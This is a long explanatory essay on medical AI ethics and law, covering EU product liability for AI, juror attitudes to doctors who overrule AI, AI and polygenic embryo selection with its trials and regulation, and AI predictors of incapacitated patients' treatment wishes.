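The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Cognizant notes that medical technology companies that build AI into their devices will be liable as manufacturers.

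If the man with sepsis had been in an EU hospital using a newly released system, his family could sue the system's manufacturer without proving that anyone had been careless. They would have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his death. This could be very hard to show for an opaque system, so the Directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the family's claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

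The Directive also addresses part of Elish's worry. If a defect and someone else's mistake together caused the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. It couldn't pay the family less by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the swelling, although it might try to recover some of the money from her hospital under national law.

However, a wrong answer doesn't by itself prove that software is defective. A court might decide that a screening program that misses 13% of cases, as its label says, is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. Some unpredictable harms could therefore still go uncompensated, which is roughly the legal version of Matthias's gap. The Directive doesn't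 cover medical services, so national malpractice law still governs claims against doctors. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How jurors might judge doctors

In the United States a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent, so doctors' fear of overruling AI depends partly on what jurors think. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly if he had followed the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge him less harshly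 for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had not used AI, about 73% if an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. These results support the AMA's fear that rejecting an AI's recommendation could be used against a doctor in court.

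Unlike real jurors, mock jurors don't deliberate or hear expert witnesses argue for days. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial. But lawyers base settlement amounts partly on what they think a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can affect doctors who never appear in court.

Hindsight may explain part of the radiologist's problem. The jurors knew that the AI had been right about this patient, but they didn't see the false alarms that the radiologist had sensibly ignored. If an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a real bleed, a radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 90 times. Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors were more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that records its system's false alarms could therefore help a doctor defend a reasonable decision to overrule it. The same records would help a patient show that a doctor had ignored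 a warning that was nearly always right.

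## Using AI to choose embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces more than one embryo, so someone has to choose which to use first. A woman takes hormones so that several of her eggs ripen at once, doctors collect the eggs, and embryologists fertilise them in a laboratory. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) reports that two to four embryos typically become blastocysts after five or six days. A blastocyst has an inner cluster of cells that will become the fetus and an outer layer that will become part of the placenta. The embryologist selects one to transfer to the womb and freezes the other viable ones, in case the first transfer fails or the couple later want another child. In the UK, about 26% of treatment cycles lead to a live birth.

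Two technologies can help people choose embryos. Image models analyze photographs or video of the embryos and rank them by their chance of producing a pregnancy. Polygenic scores use DNA from a few cells of each embryo to estimate the disease risks or traits of the child it could become. A polygenic score is often a weighted sum of many small genetic effects, so it may involve less AI than an image model. But it raises harder moral questions because it compares the children a couple might have, not just their chances of having one.

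### Ranking embryos by their chance of pregnancy

Embryologists usually grade blastocysts by eye, and they often disagree. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo for each of 100 patients. All ten chose the same embryo in only half of the cases. Software can at least give the same images the same score every time.

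Some early claims about the accuracy of AI embryo selection were misleading. A model called IVY had an area under the curve of 0.93, which means that it would score a randomly chosen embryo that had led to a pregnancy higher than one that had not 93% of the time. But Afnan and colleagues point out that most of the embryos in the test were so poor that embryologists would have discarded them anyway. Telling these from good embryos is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

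A 2023 review cited in Scientific American reported that AI predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 51% for embryologists. According to Stjepanović's *Rationalization of Reproduction* (2026), the AI reached this level by combining images with clinical data about the patient. Some clinical data, such as a woman's age, help predict whether she will become pregnant but don't help in choosing between embryos from the same cycle, since her age is the same for all of them.

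The largest randomised trial, reported in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to AI. It enrolled 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, each with at least two early blastocysts. An embryologist first chose an embryo for every woman by standard grading. Half of the women received that embryo. The others received the embryo that scored highest on iDAScore, a deep-learning model that analyses time-lapse video. Neither the women nor their doctors knew which method had been used.

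In the iDAScore group, 248 of 533 women (46.5%) had a clinical pregnancy (one with a fetal heartbeat), compared with 257 of 533 (48.2%) in the standard grading group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software as no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points. The plausible range for the difference ran from 7.7 points lower with iDAScore to 4.3 points higher, so the trial did not show that iDAScore was as good as standard grading, or that it was worse. Live birth rates were 39.8% with iDAScore and 43.5% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

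The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) says that the trial "showed no harm" from AI selection. This is too generous, because a shortfall of 7.7 points would mean 77 fewer pregnancies for every 1,000 women. In the iDAScore group, the software and the embryologists picked the same embryo for 65.8% of the women, so the software could not have made any difference for them. If the 1.7-point gap was real, it would therefore be about five points among the remaining third.

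The gap was largest among women whose embryos were all frozen before the first transfer. Of these women, 49.5% became pregnant with iDAScore and 61.3% without it, whereas iDAScore did slightly better with fresh embryos. Illingworth and colleagues can't explain the difference and think it may be chance. It is still a little worrying, because these women had more embryos to choose from, and a good ranking should help most when there are more choices. The clearest benefit was speed. Choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with the software and 208 seconds without it. Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore, funded the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report.

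A newer American trial, LOTUS, was more favourable. It tested Embryo Predict, which scores single photographs of blastocysts. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, reports that the trial, with about 440 patients at seven clinics, met its target for showing that AI-assisted selection was no worse than standard grading, but was too small to show that the software is better. LOTUS has not yet been peer reviewed. Innolitics's summary of the regulatory file gives pregnancy rates of 72.9% with the software and 68.0% without it, but counts only 283 of the 444 enrolled patients as evaluable. If the rates come from those 283, chance alone could move the difference by about 11 points either way.

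The FDA (2026) cleared Embryo Predict in May. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool*, the software is for embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable, and its score supplements her judgement. LOTUS is therefore evidence about embryologists working with AI, whereas in the iDAScore trial the software's top score determined which embryo was chosen.

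It isn't clear that embryologists make good use of advice from AI. *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos* (Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program called ERICA. Nineteen embryologists each looked at images from 20 to 150 simulated IVF cycles and chose the embryos they thought most likely to be euploid, meaning that they have the normal number of chromosomes. Embryos with the wrong number rarely lead to a live birth. ERICA's first choice was euploid significantly more often than the embryologists' was. The embryologists then saw ERICA's ranking and could change their answers. Many did, but overall their choices didn't get significantly better or worse.

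So a better adviser did not lead to better decisions, at least in this simulation. Six of the researchers have stakes in IVF technology companies, which makes the poor result for human-AI teamwork more credible than the good result for ERICA. General-purpose chatbots do not seem useful for this choice. European Medical Journal's *AI in Embryology* describes a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all had limited ability to predict live births from images of 151 transferred embryos.

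Dirican explains that ranking embryos changes only the order in which they are transferred. Even a perfect ranking therefore could not give a couple more children from the same embryos if they eventually used them all. A good ranking could still spare a woman months of failed attempts, so the number of transfers before a pregnancy is a better test than the final number of births. A trial of iDAScore listed by Syfrah will measure this. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises clinics to proceed with caution and says that, for now, the only advantages of AI grading are in laboratory workflow.

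### How much a polygenic score can change

Suppose a couple has n embryos and transfers the one with the highest polygenic score for some trait. Compared with picking at random, the expected gain in standard deviations of the trait is approximately

gain ≈ i(n) × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score explains. The term i(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.564 for two embryos, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. The formula halves R² because a couple's embryos are siblings, and the variance of scores among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

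With five embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain is 1.163 × 0.158, or about 0.18 standard deviations. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a little under three points, while two siblings differ by about 12 points on average. Ten embryos would raise the gain only to 0.24 standard deviations. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Ehud Karavani and colleagues, similarly estimated a likely gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height.

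The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, that the parents did not pair up according to the trait, and that the score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers. It also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, which often doesn't happen. If each of the five embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the couple transfers them from the highest score down until one leads to a birth, the expected gain falls from 0.18 to about 0.10.

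Scores for traits such as education also tend to be less accurate within families, because part of their predictive power comes from things siblings share, such as their parents' income. Halving the effective R² would reduce the gain to 0.13, assuming a birth is certain. Scores are usually less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, since most of the research has used European volunteers. If the R² were a quarter as large, the gain would be half as large.

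For diseases, the same small shift can sound much larger. A common model assumes that people develop a disease when their underlying liability to it passes a threshold. In this model, if a disease affects 1% of people, choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five using a score with an R² of 0.05 would reduce the risk to about 0.6%. A company could truthfully advertise a 40% reduction, though about 250 couples would have to select their embryos this way to prevent one case. The benefit would be greater for a couple with a strong family history, if the score worked well for them.

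Selecting for one trait may also change another. In *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (2021), Patrick Turley and colleagues warned that some genetic variants associated with more education are also associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

### What companies sell and professional bodies advise

Clinics can already buy several image models. Chang lists CHLOE Blast, which in September 2025 became the first such tool to receive FDA clearance, and two Vitrolife products with European approval. Femtech Insider reports that Embryo Predict is on sale in the United States, Europe and the UK. Chang also reports that 53.2% of IVF professionals in a 2025 survey used AI of some kind, up from 24.8% in 2022, though these figures cover far more than choosing embryos.

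Polygenic selection is a smaller and more contentious business, mostly in the United States. Orchid screens embryos for genetic diseases and for risks such as schizophrenia. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, which both launched embryo services in 2025, have also offered predictions of traits such as height and IQ. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight as much as $50,000.

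Geneticists' organisations have been much more critical of polygenic selection than fertility doctors have been of image models. The European Society of Human Genetics called it "an unproven, unethical practice" in 2022. A year later, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said that polygenic testing of embryos was not yet appropriate for clinical use and that nobody should offer it. *Balancing Technology, Ethics, and Society* (Aufieri and Mastrocola, 2025), a review of the ethical literature, similarly criticises companies for selling such tests without robust validation.

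### Hidden selection and built-in values

An image model could select embryos for a trait nobody asked for, such as sex. Researchers have reported differences in how male and female embryos develop in their first days. Afnan and colleagues worry that a model might use these differences to predict pregnancy and so favour one sex, even if the parents wanted to leave the sex to chance.

The iDAScore trial found no sign of this. Boys made up 53.5% of the babies in the iDAScore group and 58.6% in the other. But with only about 200 births in each group, the trial could have missed a shift of a few percentage points. Both figures are above the usual 51% or so. This may be chance, or embryologists themselves may have been favouring male embryos without knowing it.

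A common reply to critics of AI selection is that embryologists already rank embryos by eye. They can't always say why one embryo looks better than another, and few patients ask. Anyone who objects to hidden criteria should therefore compare the software with the embryologist it would replace. However, embryologists' habits vary between clinics, while thousands of clinics could install the same model. Aufieri and Mastrocola note the concern that a small bias could then alter the make-up of a population. Such wide use would also make a sex bias easier to detect, provided clinics reported the sex of the babies and someone compiled the figures.

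Developers build other values into the ranking openly when they choose which outcome to train the model to predict. Suppose embryo A has a 50% chance of starting a pregnancy, but one in five of those pregnancies would miscarry. Embryo B has a 46% chance, and one in ten would miscarry. A model trained to predict pregnancy would rank A first, while one trained to predict live birth would rank B first, because B has a 41.4% chance of a live birth and A has a 40% chance. A woman who has already had three miscarriages might prefer B even if its chance of a live birth were somewhat lower than A's. If nobody asks her, the ranking is a case of machine paternalism, a term Afnan and colleagues use for black-box embryo selection.

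Neither model would account for the health of the future child. Some researchers have suggested that certain harmful traits might even be linked to a higher chance of pregnancy. Aufieri and Mastrocola therefore want trials to follow the children after birth.

### Telling parents and letting them opt out

Julian Koplin, Molly Johnston, Amy Webb and their colleagues argue that clinics should tell patients when they use AI to assess embryos. Koplin's reason, quoted in Monash University's *Ethical concerns over AI choosing which embryos may be born*, is that some patients may have "genuine moral objections" to AI helping to decide which children they have. He thinks these patients should ideally be able to opt out.

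Many patients never had a reason to object to an embryologist's judgement, but some do have a reason to object to a machine's, so a new tool could give them a new right even if they have never had much control over this choice. Refusing AI also has unusually little downside here. Going by the timings in the iDAScore trial, it would take an embryologist about three extra minutes, and there is no good evidence that it would reduce the patient's chance of a baby. The downside would grow if better models appeared or if embryologists lost the skill of grading by eye.

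Telling patients only that the clinic uses AI would not tell them much. Afnan and colleagues say that most patients need to know the likely benefits and risks, and how certain those are, but not how quickly each embryo's cells divided. For an image model, a clinic could explain in a few sentences that the software ranks embryos by their chance of leading to pregnancy, that the largest trial failed to show that one such model is as good as an embryologist, and that nobody has ruled out a small effect on the baby's sex.

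### Savulescu's case for selection

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of Afnan's co-authors, has long defended choosing embryos for more than their chance of survival. In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), he argued that parents should select the child, of those they could have, whom they expect to have the best life, based on the available information. His first example is a couple with two embryos, one of which has a genetic predisposition to asthma. Most people would see a reason to choose the other. Savulescu thinks this is because asthma tends to make life go worse, and a non-medical trait such as poor memory can do that too. If so, parents have the same kind of reason to select for good memory or intelligence. He thought others might use this moral reason to persuade parents, but he did not want the state to force them.

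One difficulty is that selection doesn't improve any particular child's life. If the couple choose the second embryo, they have a different child, not the same child without asthma. A child whose parents ignored the scores can't usually complain that they made her worse off, since otherwise she would not have existed. Savulescu can reply that it is still better to create a life with less suffering. Many people accept this for a severe childhood disease but find it much less convincing for a gain of three IQ points.

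Parents also disagree about what makes a life good. A company might combine an embryo's risks of diabetes, depression and heart disease into one health score, but somebody has to decide how much each risk counts. Two couples facing the same risks could reasonably want different weights. Savulescu's principle therefore gives parents a reason to look at the predictions without giving them one to accept a company's ranking.

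His argument also depends on the information being good enough to act on. Afnan and colleagues opposed the clinical use of AI to rank embryos in 2021 because no trial had yet tested it. Polygenic scores are even harder to test, since a trial that measured adult IQ or heart disease would take decades. When the expected gain is a tenth of a standard deviation, a couple could reasonably decide that it isn't worth the cost, or the delay of another round of egg collection if they need more embryos to choose from.

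### Disability, justice and dignity

Disability advocates have long objected that selecting against a condition expresses a negative judgement about people who live with it. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection. A standard reply is that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult anyone who has it. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects a child she is already going to have, while selection replaces one possible child with another. A better reply is that parents may simply want to avoid hardship they doubt they could manage. The objection has more force against a company that ranks embryos from best to worst and advertises the result, because this adds a public ranking of lives to the parents' private choice.

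The objection applies less directly to image models, which aren't designed to predict disability. However, Aufieri and Mastrocola point out that a model could give embryos lower scores for traits that make them less likely to implant, and some of those traits might be linked to disability.

Reproductive justice, an idea that Black women activists in the United States developed in the 1990s, concerns whether people have the means to make reproductive choices, as well as the right to. It includes the ability to have children, not to have them, and to raise them in safety. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, apply it to medical AI by asking whom a tool leaves out. Most people cannot afford a $50,000 polygenic service, and a family of African ancestry that could would probably get a less accurate prediction for the same price.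 Image models might widen access if they made IVF cheaper, but the three minutes they save are a tiny part of the cost of a cycle.

Some people object to any selection of embryos. If an embryo has the full moral status of a person from conception, ranking it against its siblings treats a human being as a product. Stjepanović thinks that AI makes this worse by turning conception into a technical problem to optimise. She also cites Jürgen Habermas, who feared that children designed by their parents might not feel that their lives were their own. These worries are serious, but the objection to ranking embryos applies just as much when an embryologist does it with a microscope. Habermas's fear applies mainly to polygenic selection, where a gain of 0.18 standard deviations is still far from designing a child. The greater danger may be that parents who have paid for a clever child will expect too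 much of them.

The dignity objection is more useful for distinguishing between ranking embryos and discarding them. A couple can still use an embryo that software ranks last, but not one that the clinic has thrown away. Stjepanović describes lawsuits in the United States in which patients say companies misled them about a chromosome test, leading them to discard viable embryos. In one case, an embryo the test had marked as seriously abnormal became a healthy baby. The clinics in the iDAScore trial did not reject any embryo because of a low score. This is a sensible rule for any ranking tool, at least until someone shows that embryos below a certain score almost never lead to a birth.

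### Whether choosing who is born is a special case

A ranking of embryos can determine who is born even if it doesn't change how many children are born. If a couple wants one child and the first transfer succeeds, their other embryos may stay frozen permanently. This choice may seem too important to ever leave to a machine.

In ordinary conception, nobody chooses which sperm reaches the egg, and people don't think a human should. If two embryos looked equally good, few patients would mind if the embryologist tossed a coin. So there seems to be no general duty for a person to decide who is born. People mostly object to decisions made for bad reasons, or for reasons the parents would reject.

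An image model that ranks embryos by their chance of a healthy birth serves a goal that nearly all IVF patients share. If good trials showed that it ranked them better than embryologists do, letting it choose would be fairly similar to letting software decide which diabetic patients need an eye specialist. The higher stakes mainly call for better evidence and a check for hidden selection. The philosopher Michael Sandel, whom Stjepanović also discusses, thinks people should treat life as a gift and limit their control over it. On his view, software that ranked embryos only by their chance of a birth might be less troubling than parents choosing their child's traits.

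Choosing embryos by traits is different because there is no agreed goal against which to test the software. It also differs from most treatment choices, such as how much illness to accept for a longer life, where the patient's values have authority because she will live with the result. In embryo selection, the child will live with the result, but she has no values yet. Parents are the natural people to decide because they will raise her, though they have less authority over her than over themselves. Handing the choice to a company's default ranking would weaken even that justification, because the company won't raise her.

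In trait selection, software may supply predictions if they are accurate, but parents should set any priorities, and the law may reasonably restrict which priorities they can act on. Embryo selection is not unique in limiting what people should delegate to AI.

### Rules in the UK, the United States and Germany

| | UK | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image ranking software | Allowed | Allowed; FDA reviews it as a medical device | Allowed, but the law limits how many embryos clinics create |
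| Choosing sex for non-medical reasons | Banned | Legal | Banned |
| Polygenic selection | Not a permitted reason to test an embryo | No federal limit | Not permitted for ordinary risks or traits |

In the UK, clinics need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The law lets them test embryos only for listed purposes, such as finding a serious inherited condition that the family is at particular risk of passing on. It also bans any practice "designed to secure" a child of one sex, except to avoid certain diseases. An image model that accidentally favoured boys would probably fall outside this wording, because nobody had designed it to do so. The law also makes its own value judgement by barring clinics from preferring an embryo known to have an abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious disability. This prevents deaf parents, for example, from choosing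 a deaf child.

The United States regulates embryo-selection software more than the choice of embryo. The FDA cleared Embryo Predict by finding it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a lower standard than proving that it leads to more births. Laboratories generally sell polygenic tests without FDA review. State law can matter too. In 2024, after someone accidentally destroyed a clinic's frozen embryos, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos outside the womb count as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Legislators soon gave clinics immunity, but the ruling shows that a state could treat discarding an embryo very differently from ranking it last.

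Germany is stricter about creating embryos. Its Embryo Protection Act bars doctors from fertilising more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle, which leaves fewer embryos for software to rank, though many interpret the rule flexibly. Genetic testing is legal only if there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or of damage likely to cause a miscarriage or stillbirth, and an ethics commission must approve each case. The European Union also regulates image models as medical devices, and Santangelo and colleagues note that its AI Act will add duties from August 2028.

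National rules are easier to enforce on clinics than on information. In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that some British couples had obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight for scoring. The HFEA regards polygenic selection as unlawful in British clinics. But if two embryos look equally healthy, a clinic probably could not tell whether a couple preferred one because of a score they had bought abroad.

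## Using AI to decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Unlike an embryo, an adult in a coma usually had wishes that she can no longer express, so her surrogate has to rely on substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would decide if she could and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Software that predicts a patient's wishes can help only with the factual question.

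Ideally, the patient has left written instructions, known as an advance directive. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and a directive often fails to cover the situation the patient ends up in. In either case, doctors usually turn to the patient's relatives.

### How well relatives predict

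The usual estimate is that relatives and other surrogates correctly predict a patient's treatment preferences about 68% of the time. It comes from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, and *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the plausible range as 63% to 72%. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that in the review's 16 studies, patients said whether they would want ventilation, cardiopulmonary resuscitation or other treatments in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The review covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58% of the time about treatment if the patient developed dementia.

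Later research reports similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%, in its review of studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment. Planning ahead seems to help less than one would expect. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which people who took part in advance care planning were not significantly better at reporting their partners' preferences.

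A high accuracy score can mean little when nearly all patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 192 were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes every time would have done better. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance. The 68% figure from the 2006 review isn't enough to tell whether that is true of the surrogates it covered, because it doesn't show how evenly the patients were divided in each scenario.

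Relatives may also base their predictions partly on what they would want for themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* describes an October 2026 study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. Support for life-sustaining treatment was 39.8% when the patient's cognition had been normal and 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when patients had left a directive requesting the treatment, support was 18.6 percentage points lower for those with dementia. People who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. But the descriptions left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive. The patients were also imaginary, and relatives who know a real patient might predict that person's wishes better.

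Doctors' orders don't reliably reflect what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched the preferences they had expressed in only 30.2% of cases.

### Predicting wishes from similar people

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in detail a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and about which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want a given treatment.

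Georg Starke and colleagues report the first machine-learning patient preference predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to train three models to predict whether a person would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, one used data that a hospital would probably have in its records, and one added more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did. The best model reached 70.6% accuracy on people whose answers were not in the training data.

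That figure should also be compared with a baseline. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* drew on the same survey programme and found that 58.6% of 1,430 Swiss adults wanted CPR. The two samples aren't identical, but always predicting "yes" would probably have been right nearly 60% of the time, which makes the best model roughly 12 percentage points more accurate. That is a real gain, but the test covered only one treatment, and participants were saying what they would want in an emergency they had not yet faced.

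### Predicting wishes from a patient's own words

Critics objected that Rid and Wendler's predictor would treat a patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a personalised version called the P4. The P4 would be a general language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. If that person later lost capacity, a doctor or relative could describe the medical situation and ask the model what that person would probably have wanted.

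Ideally, the patient would have chosen in advance which material to include. In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that a hospital could run the model on its own computers, so that private messages need not go to an outside company. They also say they have not yet finished a prototype, so the evidence for the P4 comes from related systems.

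Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could learn a person's priorities from examples. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five examples, barely above chance, and rose to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Real patients may be less consistent than synthetic ones, and their old emails would rarely contain anything as informative as 28 treatment choices.

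Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind that simulated 1,052 people using long interviews about their lives. They suggest that a P4 with roughly the study's 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. But in that study, 85% meant that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations would match them on only 68% of questions, no better than the surrogates in the 2006 review.

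Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no predictor of either kind had entered clinical use 18 years after the idea was first proposed, and they blame the design. Most proposals would supply a few general preferences, much as an advance directive does. But the family of a patient in intensive care might have to decide one night whether a surgeon should operate on a brain injury, and a week later whether to continue treatment that is achieving less than hoped.

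### Accuracy and authority

Suppose an 80-year-old woman needs a ventilator to survive and has left no directive. A predictor estimates that 70% of people like her would refuse it. If doctors withheld the ventilator from 100 such patients, they would do what 70 of them wanted, but the other 30 would die without treatment they would have wanted. The model could not identify those 30 because its data does not distinguish them from the other 70.

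Her daughter might be slightly less accurate than the prediction, but she might remember that her mother watched her husband spend his last month on a ventilator and said she never wanted that for herself. That is a reason specific to this patient, unlike the fact that most women of her age and religion refuse ventilation. Doctors could tell all 100 families the same fact, including the 30 for whom the prediction is wrong.

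*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a decision should reflect the individual's own values, so basing it on broad correlations threatens her autonomy. A defender of the predictor can reply that the woman presumably cared about getting the treatment she wanted, and that ignoring good evidence because it is impersonal would give more patients treatment they didn't want. This reply seems right, though incomplete. If the daughter had no idea what her mother wanted, it would be foolish to disregard the 70%.

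However, an accurate prediction doesn't give anyone the authority to decide, which is why doctors would ask the woman herself if she were awake. Suppose she had signed a statement years earlier asking doctors to follow the predictor. Her statement would give the predictor her authority without making it more accurate. If she had instead named her daughter to decide, the daughter would have that authority even if she were right less often than the predictor.

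Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, who have criticised the P4, propose that it could draft an advance directive while the person is still well enough to correct it. Once she had read, changed and signed the draft, it would record her own decision, and she would have had a chance to fix any mistakes that remained.

Even as evidence, 70% may not be enough to act on. As with other treatment thresholds, the cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly letting the woman die is four times as bad as wrongly ventilating her, doctors should withhold the ventilator only when the probability that she would refuse is above 80%. Starting ventilation also leaves time to learn more, because doctors can withdraw it later.

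### Missing reasons and changed minds

Before publishing their own predictor, Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient would want treatment in a coma can help even if nobody knows why. They also suggest that a P4 could give reasons for people to assess. In their example, it cites a 1990 email by a man called John, whose friend's father had been left unable to communicate by a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to live like that.

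The email would deserve to be taken just as seriously if software had only found it and made no prediction. For a family with 20 years of messages to search, a tool that found such passages might be more useful than one that gave a percentage. Relatives could also check whether John had written something different later.

A patient's old writing can also mislead, because people often post a flattering version of their lives on social media and may hide views that their friends would dislike. Earp and colleagues answer that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that a P4 could leave out social media. Starke and Jox worry that a model with little personal material may fall back on opinions common in its original training data. The P4 would then have much the same fault as the group-based predictor, but would be harder to recognise as impersonal.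 Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that testing and better fine-tuning could address.

The possibility that the patient would have changed her mind is harder to deal with. A healthy young person might write that life without legs would not be worth living, but the Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end of life medical decisions* (2025) points out that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury, even quadriplegia, than before it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* estimates that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

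Earp and colleagues note that advance directives go out of date too, and that a P4 could include material from the patient's last few weeks. This material would help if she had changed her mind shortly before the injury, but not if the injury would change it. A prediction that a patient would refuse treatment should therefore probably count for less when she may recover enough to be asked. It should also count for less if a patient who once dreaded dementia now has it and seems to enjoy her days.

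### What families and hospitals could gain or lose

Deciding for a relative can be agonising, but earlier research on tragic choices found that parents who suffered from such a decision did not always want to give it up. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports the same mixed feelings in interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

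*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator and whose kidneys are failing. Her children must decide about dialysis while trying to remember what she once told them. They might find it hard to resist a direct answer from an AI, and a son who disagreed with it might feel that he now had to prove his case.

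Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that they could choose not to see the prediction unless the patient was known to want it used. A disagreement could be useful if it made the son notice that he was deciding out of his own fear of losing her. As with doctors who review AI advice, a simple precaution would be to ask the family what they think, and why, before showing them the prediction.

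The surrogates in the interviews also feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. The fear about money is reasonable, because if a hospital receives a fixed payment for each patient, every extra week on a ventilator reduces its profit, and it saves money when a predictor wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment. Earp and colleagues themselves include prolonged hospital stays among the burdens that a P4 might reduce.

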